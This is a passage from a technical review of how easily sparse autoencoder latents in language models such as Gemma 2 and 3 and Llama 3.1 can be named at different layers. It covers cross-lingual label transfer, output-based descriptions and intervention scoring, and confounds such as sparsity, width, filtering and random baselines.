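| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | roughly flat |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | high in early layers, falls in the second half |
| All three | English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers |

The last row matters most because its two texts share only their meaning. Unrelated English and Russian sentences overlap by 0.13 on average. If both texts activate the same number of latents, an overlap of $J$ means that they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of them. At the peak, the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase would then share about 73% of their active latents, compared with 23% for unrelated sentences.

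This supports the expectation that latents follow meaning most closely somewhat before the midpoint. The pattern also looks robust, since it kept its shape when Karne used dictionaries 16 times as large, or dictionaries with a higher L0. The two smaller Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters, gave similar results. In Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope dictionaries, overlaps were lower throughout (e.g. 0.48 for script), but the overlap in meaning again peaked in the middle of the network.

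### Do the labels carry over too?

Two texts can share many latents even if the names of those latents are poor. Karne therefore tested individual labels in Gemma 3 27B, at the four layers for which Neuronpedia provides them:

1. Find a latent that fires on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence.
2. Look up its label, which Claude Sonnet wrote from the texts that activate the latent most. Keep the latent only if the label describes content, and not a script, a language or a specific token.
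3. Check whether the latent also fires on other versions of the same sentence. If it doesn't, count a miss.

The table gives the percentage of misses. The model has 62 layers, so layer 31 is the midpoint.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
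| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Latents miss the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrase at layer 53, but only 1.4 times as often at layer 16. The ratio grows with depth because misses in Serbian increase and misses in English fall by half.

The comparison with English somewhat overstates the problem because every latent in the test had already fired on the English original, which gives the English paraphrase an advantage. Neither Serbian script played a part in choosing the latents, so comparing the two scripts avoids this bias. Cyrillic has 1.02 times as many misses as Latin at layer 16 and 1.35 times as many at layer 53. The ratio was almost the same with labels from Google's Gemini Flash Lite, which suggests that the cause lies in the latents rather than in one labelling model.

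Karne thinks the likely cause is how often the model saw each form in training. English makes up 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin letters. The misses follow the same order, which makes the explanation plausible, but the study does not test it by varying the training data.

The study counts a latent as missing its concept if it is inactive at the last token of the sentence, which is usually a full stop. A latent for musical instruments could fire on the Serbian word for a violin bow and still count as a miss if it was inactive by the end. The percentages therefore show how reliably a latent stays active to the end of a sentence, and they probably overstate how often it fails to respond to its concept at all.

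Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept, even partly, in only 58%. In the other 42%, the latent fired on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the concept. For instance, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The exact percentages are uncertain because Karne was the only judge and could see the layer and script of each case.

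### No name, or a name of the wrong size?

The hand check can show that a name is too broad or too narrow. A name is too broad if the latent does not fire on some texts that contain the concept, and too narrow if the latent fires on texts without it. In both cases, the latent differs from one that has no name, which fires on texts with nothing in common.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *DECODE*, a tool for diagnosing bad descriptions. Some descriptions fail because they leave out a shared word part or topic. Other failures come from the latent, which may respond to no coherent pattern or may cover an arbitrary part of a concept. For example, two latents might divide mathematical terms between them with no clear boundary. Only a latent with no coherent pattern is truly nameless. A better describer could fix the failures that come from the description.

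Paulo and colleagues' "buffer" latent has a name that is clearly too narrow. It is an early latent, at layer 8 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B, but names can be too narrow at any depth. Broadening its description to cover "buff" and "Buffy" raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. If the scorer correctly rejected every inactive snippet, it recognised only 48% of the active ones with the narrow description and 86% with the broad one.

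In this case the low score correctly signalled a bad name. A name that is too broad can escape notice, because detection usually compares active snippets with random inactive ones. Suppose a concept appears in 1,000 of a million snippets, and the latent fires on only 500 of those. The concept's name fits all 500 active snippets and just 500 of the 999,500 inactive ones. Even with a perfect scorer, the balanced accuracy is

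$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{999{,}000}{999{,}500}\right) > 0.999$$

The score is almost perfect, although the latent ignores half of what its name covers. If the name were too narrow instead and fitted only half of the active snippets, the score would drop to about 0.75. So a good detection score is decent evidence that a name is not too narrow, but weak evidence that it is not too broad. (A name as broad as "nouns" would still score badly, since it fits most random snippets.)

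In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this blind spot at layer 12 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. They showed GPT-4.1-mini texts that activate a latent, without describing the latent, and asked it to write ten similar texts. A latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires.

They sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million and kept 2,061. The rest fired too rarely, or often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Of those they kept, 1,347 (65%) scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. But 82 of these fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Excluding those 82 would lower the nameable share from 65% to 61%.

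People confirmed that the new texts were suitable. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for real examples. So only a minority of latents at this layer seem to have names that are far too broad, at least among those common enough to test. Such names may be more common among the latents that Tian and colleagues excluded, and average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries.

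In some of these cases, a more specific latent may be firing instead. For example, a mathematics latent can fail to fire on a text about algebra because a separate algebra latent fires, an effect called feature absorption. Absorption could explain some of the Serbian misses, but Karne did not check which other latents fired.

A latent at layer 24, in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, shows how hard it can be to tell these faults apart. It has a long description about logical operators and conjunctions, but in all three examples that Paulo and colleagues give, the latent fires on the word "plus", so "plus" might be a better name. The description still gets a simulation score of 0.73 because it leads the scorer to the right word.

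The other latent, at layer 16, is described as responding to words that connect clauses or indicate movement, but this description has a simulation score of only 0.04. Most of the sentences that activate the latent do mention motion, so the description captures something about the context but fails to identify the right words. The latent may be badly described or may have no simple name, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

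### Are middle layers the easiest or the hardest to name?

Middle-layer latents may be the most nameable, because middle layers represent concepts and people already have words for many concepts. The Claude latents make this idea attractive, and the overlap between English and Russian supports part of it. The middle-layer peak on CE-Bench also fits, although that benchmark depends on the most responsive latents rather than a typical one.

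The opposite view is that middle layers are the hardest, because their latents are far from both the input and the output. Paulo and colleagues argue that describing a latent from the text that activates it requires approximating everything the model computed up to that point. Describing it from its effects only requires noticing a pattern in the output, but this is easiest close to the output. For a middle latent, there is already a lot of computation to approximate, and the effects on the output are still hard to see. This view is consistent with the low scores at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B in *Jumping Ahead* and the lower human ratings in the middle of vision transformers.

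The two views differ on how a describer finds a name. If a latent stands for a familiar concept, the describer can recognise it from examples without following the computation, so its distance from the output hardly matters. If it stands for a distinction that the model uses but people have no word for, examples are less help, and a latent far from the output is also hard to describe by its effect on the output. Middle layers probably contain both kinds, but nobody has counted them. Paulo and colleagues found that scores were level after the first few layers of Gemma 2 9B, which is evidence against a strong form of either view.

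Names could fit better in some layers than in others even if their scores are the same. Templeton and colleagues point out that abstract names are especially hard to check because a latent may represent something more specific than its examples reveal. To learn what the code error latent responds to, they had to test it on several programming languages, ordinary prose and different kinds of mistake, far more than automated scoring involves.

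The label study suggests that names hold up fairly well through the middle of the larger models. In Gemma 3 27B, misses on English paraphrases fell between layer 16 and the midpoint, while misses in Serbian stayed at about 21% and rose only in the second half of the network. The 12-billion-parameter model shows much the same pattern. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, Serbian misses had already risen from 14% at layer 7 to 36% at layer 13, so names may stop carrying over to Serbian earlier in small models.

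## Are late-layer latents easier to name by what they make the model say?

Many late-layer latents are easier to name by what they make the model say. In the last third of Gemma 2's layers, latents tend to have a clear effect on the next word, and the tokens that activate them often give little hint of it. It is less certain how much output names raise the share of latents that people can name, because studies of these names use different tests and rarely try to name the same latents by both input and output.

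### Why activating text can mislead near the output

The last layers of a language model turn what the model has computed about a text into a score for every possible next token. A latent in these layers may represent a word that is about to come. It then fires on whatever precedes that word, which could be almost anything.

Paulo and colleagues found a latent at layer 32 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B that, when activated, makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, but these places share no simple pattern. Its detection score is only 0.6, and guessing gives 0.5.

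A describer could in principle write "places where a word about reputation is likely to follow". To find this pattern, it would have to work out what the model predicted at each point, and the scorer would have to do the same for new texts. The snippets often include the word that followed, but the model may have predicted a different one. Paulo and colleagues think that a model's predictions may be especially hard to work out if the model is highly capable.

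The closing-parenthesis latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M is also easier to name from its output. To find out what activates it, Cunningham and colleagues took 20 texts on which it fired at no less than half its maximum strength. They removed the previous layer's latents one at a time and measured how far the closing-parenthesis latent's activation fell. Several earlier latents fed into it, responding to different situations that come before a closing parenthesis.

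Some latents can be named well both by what they fire on and by what they make the model say. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the score of "s" as the next token. Two other latents also fire on apostrophes, but in contexts such as "I'll" and "don't". "Apostrophes" fits all three latents, so telling them apart requires knowing what comes after the apostrophe.

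### How intervention scoring works

Paulo and colleagues built a separate procedure for naming a latent by its effect and testing the name:

1. Collect 40 passages on which the latent fires, from weakly to strongly, and cut each one off at the first token where it fires. Ten passages are for writing the description and 30 for testing it.
2. In the ten passages, turn the latent up at the last token and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. Llama 3.1 8B reads these lists and summarises what the latent promotes.
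3. Let Gemma continue each of the 30 test passages by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent turned up.
4. Show each continuation to Llama 3.1 8B, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. Measure how probable Llama finds the description as the way to complete this statement.

The intervention score is the average rise in the log probability of the description:

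$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a passage, $z$ is the description, $i$ is a text generated with the latent turned up, and $g$ is one generated normally. Suppose Llama gives the description "reputation" a probability of 0.2% after $g$ and 2% after $i$. This pair adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the average. A pair adds zero if the description fits both texts equally well.

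The score would mean little if researchers could turn latents up as far as they liked. A strong enough push makes a model repeat one word whatever the passage, and that is trivially easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at a fixed strength, which they define as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities:

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

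The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the normal probabilities $p$ and the altered ones $p_I$ are the same, and grows as the difference between them increases. For each latent, a search finds the push that brings $\sigma$ to within about 10% of a chosen value.

### Effects become easier to describe with depth

Average intervention scores are very low in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B and higher in the later ones. The intervention strength was fixed, so the low early scores can't be explained by early latents having a weaker total effect. Paulo and colleagues also ran the same procedure on a dictionary of random directions, whose effects remained impossible to describe even in late layers, so closeness to the output doesn't explain the rise by itself.

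The method may still put early latents at a disadvantage. The describing model is given only changes to the next token, and the test continuations are at most eight tokens long. An early latent could consistently affect the content of a whole paragraph without immediately promoting any particular word.

At layer 32, Paulo and colleagues compared intervention scores with fuzzing scores for names drawn from activating text. The correlation was slightly negative, so latents with poor input names had, on average, slightly more describable effects. Many latents that the usual procedure would leave without a good name therefore have one based on their output, though a poor input name is only a weak sign of a good output name. There was little correlation in the early layers, because hardly any latent there scored well on intervention. There was also little at layer 41, the last layer, and Paulo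 and colleagues have no clear explanation why.

### Input latents and output latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles without using descriptions. For each latent they took the 20 tokens that its direction favours most. They found these by applying the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual vector into a score for each token, directly to the latent's direction. They then calculated two scores:

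- **Input score:** Find the token that activates the latent most in each of up to 100 sentences. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are among the 20.
- **Output score:** Give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turn the latent up strongly. The score is the rise in the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, with a small correction for its rank.

Two of their examples show the contrast. A latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is nearly zero. Turning it up moderately has no clear effect, and turning it up a lot makes the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 promotes the token "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up to a suitable strength makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose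 hair is a mess.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random residual-stream latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the dictionaries with 16,000 latents:

| Depth | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| First half | high | near zero |
| Between the half and two thirds | low | low |
| Last third | near zero | high |

Few latents scored high on both. Those that did often promoted a word that commonly goes with their input. For example, one latent at layer 18 of the smaller model has "contact" as its top input token, and turning it up makes the model write "lenses".

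These results support the rise in intervention scores, although Arad and colleagues used a different measure and did not equalise the total effect of each push. A late latent with a low input score may still be easy to name from its input, because the score requires the activating tokens to match the tokens that the direction favours. For example, a latent that fires on dog breeds and promotes "bark" would get an input score of zero. Latents between the two regions may also be nameable despite their low scores, since a latent for an abstract idea may have no characteristic token.

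Even late latents differ a lot in how much they affect the output, and discarding those with low output scores made steering in the later layers more successful. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark in which researchers turn up a latent to bring a given concept into the text. When they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average benchmark score for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The later layer started higher and gained less, as one would expect if more of its latents already had a clear output role.

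### Reading the role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted output latents across whole dictionaries without running any text through the model. A latent has one vector in the encoder, which determines when it fires, and another in the decoder, which it adds to the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, they multiplied each by the model's own token matrices:

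$$\ell_E = w_{\text{enc}}\,W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell_U = w_{\text{dec}}\,W_U$$

$W_E$ holds the embeddings of the input tokens and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The list $\ell_E$ therefore shows which input tokens should activate the latent, and $\ell_U$ shows which output tokens it should promote. Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its list passes three tests:

- **Spelling:** The top ten tokens resemble one another as strings, as "http" and "https" do.
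- **Meaning:** The model's embeddings of these ten tokens point in similar directions.
- **Concentration:** Among the top 100 tokens, the scores single out a few and are not spread evenly.

A latent at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B whose top tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" passes all three. A latent whose top tokens are related words with very different spellings is less likely to pass, even if a person could name the group immediately.

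The average share that passes on the output side is 24.0% in Gemma 2 2B, 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B and 20.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so in that layer half the latents pass each test by construction. Moving all the cutoffs to a looser or stricter percentile changes the average share greatly:

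| Percentile used as cutoff | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The claim that a quarter of latents predict output tokens therefore depends on the cutoff, and other cutoffs give widely different shares. The ranking of layers by this share is much more stable. Across these cutoffs, each model's depth curve had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with its curve at the median cutoff.

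The shape of that curve differs between the models. In Llama, the output share is near zero in the first layers and climbs to over 50% in the last. The input share starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network. In both Gemma models, the output share is high at the start, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end.

The high start in Gemma probably reflects the words its early latents recognise, not words they predict. Gemma uses the same matrix for its input and output tokens, and the encoder and decoder vectors of its latents are fairly similar, so a latent that recognises "primary" will also appear to promote "primary". Arad and colleagues found near-zero output scores in Gemma's early layers, which supports this reading. Llama has two separate matrices, so its curves better distinguish recognising a word from promoting it.

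In one of two checks on their classification, Liu and Deng had Llama 3 70B judge whether a latent's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its judgments matched the classification for about 90% or more of the latents. This check compared latents that passed all three tests with latents that failed all three, so it provides little evidence about borderline cases.

Liu and Deng also removed each semantic latent at the point where it fired most strongly, and measured the change in the score of its top token. In Gemma 2 9B the median change was 1.4 at layer 5, 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. Removing a non-semantic latent from the same position changed that token's score by less than 0.05. The two latents had decoder vectors of similar length, but Liu and Deng did not match how strongly they were firing, so part of the gap may exist because the semantic latent was at its peak. The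 larger change at layer 40 is still good evidence that late latents of this kind act on the words they appear to promote.

Latents that fail the three tests may serve another function. Liu and Deng also calculated how each latent would affect attention in the next layer. They looked for latents that would make a position direct at least 95% of one head's attention to ten other latents. On average, 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B met this criterion, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Latents are most strongly involved in attention in the middle layers of all three models, and in Gemma the involvement is generally stronger for latents that are not semantic. Such a latent could have a clear role in moving information between positions even if it can't be named from the tokens at either end. However, the calculation makes all the latents in a dictionary compete at once, whereas only a few are active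 on a real token.

### Descriptions written from the output

A list of promoted tokens is not yet a description. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had GPT-4o mini write one from either of two kinds of evidence. VocabProj uses the tokens that the unembedding links to the latent's direction. TokenChange turns the latent up in 32 random passages and uses the tokens whose scores change most. They compared both with the usual descriptions from activating text, on two tests:

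- **Input test:** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate it more on average.
- **Output test:** A judge sees three sets of generated text, one made by turning up this latent and two by turning up others. The description passes if the judge matches it to the right set, which guessing achieves a third of the time.

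Descriptions from activating text generally did better on the input test, and those from the output did better on the output test. The largest gaps were 15 to 30 points, but for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B the output descriptions led by only about 6 or 7 points on the output test. Combining the evidence worked best on both. In Gemma 2 2B, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. The output test also showed a difference between sites, with the best results reaching about 66% for the residual stream but only 45–50% for MLP latents. If the judge simply guessed whenever a description was no help, the share of latents with a useful output name would be

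$$k = \frac{q - 1/3}{1 - 1/3}$$

where $q$ is the pass rate. This gives about 49% for the residual stream and 18–25% for the MLP. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that single MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, which may make their latents harder to steer with.

VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers and improved with depth. This is expected because VocabProj treats a latent's direction as if it went straight to the output, and fewer layers are left to change that direction near the end.

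Output descriptions can also change which latents count as live. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for latents that Neuronpedia lists as dead in Gemma 2 2B. The prompts activated 62% of the listed latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token, so these latents may still almost never fire on ordinary text.

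### Agreement between the two kinds of name

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to name a latent from its decoder direction alone. They added the direction to the model's activations at the layer it came from and trained the later layers to write a description. The training examples were Neuronpedia labels, which are derived from text that activates each latent. A judge checked whether the descriptions of new latents agreed with their labels.

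The table shows the percentage that agreed in three Gemma 3 models, each trained on 12,000 labels per layer:

| Approximate depth | 1B | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 19.6 | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| One half | 18.7 | 29.4 | 39.4 |
| Two thirds | 8.9 | 21.9 | 40.3 |
| Five sixths | 3.9 | 11.2 | 24.5 |

Agreement mostly falls with depth, but this does not mean that the nameable share falls. Meng and colleagues tested only latents whose labels were specific and fitted their examples well, so every latent in the table already had a plausible input name. They also point out that a direction added at a late layer passes through fewer layers before the model has to describe it, and that each layer has a different dictionary.

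Another possible reason is that a decoder direction determines what a latent does, while the labels describe what activates it. If these differ in late layers, a model could describe the direction correctly and still disagree with the label. Testing the descriptions of late-layer latents against the latents' effects would show whether this happens, but Meng and colleagues measured only agreement with the labels.

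The two kinds of name often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B, using descriptions that passed both tests. The two names were similar for 41% of latents. For 23%, the output name was a more general version of the input name, and for another 23%, the names described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the names had no clear relation.

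### How much would counting either name add?

Let $a$ be the share of latents in a layer with a good input name, $b$ the share with a good output name, and $c$ the share with both. The share with at least one is

$$N_{\text{either}} = a + b - c$$

The published results allow only a rough estimate. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the weight-based tests give a $b$ of just over 50%. If the cutoff for input names is set so that $a$ is also 50%, the combined share could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and would be about 75% if the two kinds of name were independent. In the first layers $b$ is near zero, so the combined share would stay at about 50%. A flat curve could therefore become one that rises by around 25 points. If the slight negative correlation at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B also holds in Llama, the gain would be a little larger.

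With a better describer, accepting either name would add less, because more latents would have both. Once the DAFI agent could reuse its notes, it found both names for 92% of new latents in Gemma 2 2B, so accepting either one could add at most eight percentage points there.

Accepting either name also gives each latent two chances to pass. Suppose half the latents pass an input test, and the rest take an output test that a random guess would pass a third of the time. The combined share would be 67% even if every output name were no better than a guess. A fair count would need a stricter output test, or a comparison with shuffled descriptions like the one Paulo and colleagues used for intervention scores.

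### Is "promotes these words" a name?

One objection to counting output names is that a name like "promotes 'hair'" describes what happens when the latent fires, but not when it fires. Two latents could promote the same word in different situations, and a researcher who wanted to know why the model chose that word would need to tell them apart.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a latent that fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. A name based only on its inputs or only on its outputs is misleading. Together, the inputs and outputs show that the latent helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

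On the other hand, readers can often infer something about a latent's input from its output name. A latent that helps to predict a word should fire where that word is likely, so one named "promotes words about reputation" should fire where such a word would fit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues provide some evidence for this. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based only on the output scored within 3.5 points of the usual ones on the input test. But this is an average over all layers, including early ones where a latent's direction often matches the token that activates it, so the gap could be wider near the output.

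Whether an output name is enough depends on what the reader wants to predict. It is the more useful name for steering a model, and a latent that has one counts as nameable if the test concerns the latent's effect. Explaining why the model was about to say a word also requires knowing what made the latent fire. For the closing-parenthesis latent, that means tracing several latents in the previous layer.

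## How much of the difference between layers comes from the dictionary and the scoring?

Differences in sparsity, filtering and sampling can each change a layer's measured nameable share by several percentage points, even if all layers are equally easy to interpret. Many reported differences between layers are no larger than this. In small Pythia models, naming scores fall with depth even when the weights are random, so a decline across layers does not necessarily reflect anything the model learned.

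A flaw in the method changes how layers or sites compare only if it affects some of them more than others. For example, when Paulo and colleagues showed the describing model 10 examples per latent instead of 40, the median fuzzing score in Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.76 to 0.73. If every layer loses 0.03, the depth curve moves down but keeps its shape.

### Sparsity and width

Because L0 affects naming scores, a fair comparison of layers would hold it constant. In the residual-stream dictionaries behind the flat curve for Gemma 2 9B, L0 varies a lot:

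| Layers | L0 |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30–36 |
| 3–6 | 46–66 |
| 7–12 | 38–52 |
| 13 | 30 |
| 14–15 | 55–56 |
| 16–23 | 32–35 |
| 24–25 | 54–55 |
| 26–30 | 32–33 |
| 31–39 | 51–54 |
| 40–41 | 45–49 |

The jumps in L0 probably come from the choice of dictionaries. Neighbouring layers are unlikely to differ enough to require an L0 of 52 at layer 12, a drop to 30 at layer 13 and a rise to 56 at layer 14.

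The transcoder study gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In Pythia-160M, doubling the number of active latents from 32 to 64 lowered the SAE's average fuzzing score by 2.8 points. If every doubling costs the same, the difference between two layers with L0 values $L_a$ and $L_b$ is

$$\Delta \approx -2.8\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{L_b}{L_a}\right) \text{ points}$$

L0 averages about 33 in layers 16 to 23 and 52 in layers 31 to 39, a gap that corresponds to a score difference of 0.018. The two groups have about the same median score, so at equal L0 the later layers might score almost 0.02 higher. Near the median, this would raise their nameable share by about four or five percentage points. This estimate relies on one small model, but it shows that the nameable share can rise modestly at equal L0 even when the measured curve is flat.

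The same problem affects comparisons between sites. The 16,000-latent dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B have an average L0 of 47 for the MLP output and 39 for the residual stream. At layer 23 the values are 73 and 35. The residual stream's greater sparsity alone would give it a lead of nearly one point on average, and about three points at layer 23. The two sites differed by only two points in Llama 3.1 8B.

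Extremely frequent latents probably don't explain why L0 matters, because there are too few of them to change a layer's share of nameable latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens tend to be harder to interpret, especially in less sparse dictionaries. But these make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80.

Greater width also raises scores. In Gemma 2 9B, the dictionaries with 131,000 latents beat those with 16,000 on both detection (0.74 against 0.70) and fuzzing, even though their average L0 is slightly higher. Using the same width at every layer doesn't fully solve the problem, because it could put layers that need more latents at a disadvantage. Some layers may need more, as deeper layers of the vision transformers seemed to.

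Researchers comparing layers must choose whether to match L0 or reconstruction error. Two layers with the same L0 can have very different errors, and matching the errors usually makes L0 unequal. Researchers who want to know how easily a typical latent can be named should probably match L0. Those who want to know how much of a layer they can describe should match the error, because otherwise the share of latents they can name doesn't reflect how much more the dictionary leaves out of the harder layer.

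### Dictionaries that need more training

Too little dictionary training can by itself make naming scores fall with depth. Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries for Pythia-1B on either 1 million or 1 billion tokens. With 1 million, scores were only slightly lower than with 1 billion in the earliest layers, but they declined sharply with depth. Dictionaries trained on 100 million tokens showed no overall decline in the same model. If every layer gets the same short training run, late latents could therefore seem hard to name only because their dictionaries need more data.

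More training data does not improve names indefinitely. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on 5 million to 500 million activations. The naming scores showed no steady trend, and some SAEs trained on less data scored higher than the reference SAEs trained on 500 million activations. These results are compatible with the sharp decline in Pythia-1B, since even their smallest training set was five times larger than the one used there. Ghosh and colleagues used only one layer near the middle of each model, so they could not have detected a problem confined to late layers.

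The choice of training data affects naming scores even when the amount stays the same. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on random activations with training on activations chosen to be far apart from one another. Choosing distant activations gave higher naming scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but generally made reconstruction worse. This method favours activations with a large norm, so its effects might differ between layers where activation sizes are distributed differently. Nobody has tested whether it changes how naming scores vary with depth.

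### Latents that never reach the scorer

A model needs examples to describe a latent, so researchers usually drop latents that rarely fire. In the average layer of Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the latents in the larger dictionaries fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text, compared with about 10% in the smaller dictionaries. In their intervention experiments, Paulo and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 200 times.

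This can change a depth curve if the number of excluded latents varies with depth and rare latents are harder or easier to name. Let $N$ be the nameable share of all latents that ever fire in a layer, $d$ the fraction excluded, and $r$ the share of excluded latents that are nameable. The measured share is then

$$N_{\text{measured}} = \frac{N - d\,r}{1 - d}$$

Suppose that in each of two layers, people can name 60% of all latents but only 40% of the rare ones. If filtering out rare latents removes 10% of the latents in one layer and 40% in the other, the measured shares are 62% and 73%, an 11-point gap caused entirely by the filter.

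The actual effect seems to be smaller in Gemma 2 9B. Only 15% of latents fired fewer than 200 times on the Pile, half as many as on the web text, but the median detection scores were nearly the same (0.76 on the Pile and 0.74 on the web text). Filtering therefore probably has little effect on the overall score, although these figures are averages and individual layers could differ. Filtering is a bigger concern in models such as Pythia-2.8B, where the fraction of live residual-stream latents falls steeply with depth.

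Text length also affects which latents researchers can score. Paulo and colleagues used 256-token texts and showed the describer 32-token snippets. A latent that needs more than 256 tokens of context may never fire in these texts and so drop out of the count. A latent that depends on a word 100 tokens back fires and stays in the count, but it will probably get a bad description because the snippet leaves out that word. Short texts and snippets can therefore raise or lower the nameable share, depending on how far back the relevant text is.

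When Paulo and colleagues changed the length of the examples, scores did not change significantly. That result combines layers, so it could hide an effect limited to the later ones. Latents in later layers seem more likely to depend on distant text, because more attention layers before them can bring in information from it. If so, short examples would lower scores mainly in those layers.

### Random dictionaries

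As a baseline, Paulo and colleagues applied a dictionary with random weights to the trained Gemma 2 9B. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, and a quarter of its latents scored above 0.60. The trained dictionary's median was 0.76, so its latents are much easier to describe than random directions.

When comparing layers, the baseline for each score should come from the same layer. Suppose trained dictionaries score 0.73 in one layer and 0.76 in another, and random dictionaries in those layers score 0.52 and 0.55. Training the dictionary adds 0.21 in both layers, even though the second has the higher score. Paulo and colleagues give one fuzzing baseline for the whole model, so readers can't subtract each layer's own baseline.

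Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used baselines that are harder to beat. They trained dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B but restricted one part of each to random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** Each latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
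- **Frozen encoder:** The vectors that determine when each latent fires stay random. The dictionary learns the firing thresholds and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe 200 latents from each dictionary, then use the descriptions to tell texts that activate a latent from texts that don't. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that a high naming score is not enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful directions.

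The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it may seem, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. If $d_0$ is the random starting direction, the final direction can be

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $d_0$. The dictionary can choose $u$ freely, so a large part of the direction may be meaningful. The encoder also learns without restriction, and it determines which texts activate a latent, which is what the naming test measures.

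The frozen encoder is a better test of whether people can name random firing patterns. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. This fits the low scores of the random dictionary in Gemma 2 9B and suggests that most random firing patterns are hard to describe. A dictionary could therefore reach a nameable share of 30% at a cutoff of 0.7 without having learned anything about when its latents should fire.

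Korznikov and colleagues measured naming at only one layer, but another of their tests shows why each layer needs its own baseline. The test swaps latent values between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model changes one fact about the subject while keeping others. At layer 12, the fully trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.72 and the frozen-decoder version about 0.56. At layer 19, the scores were 0.51 and 0.49. The gap between the two dictionaries was much smaller at layer 19, and the gap in their naming scores might also vary by layer.

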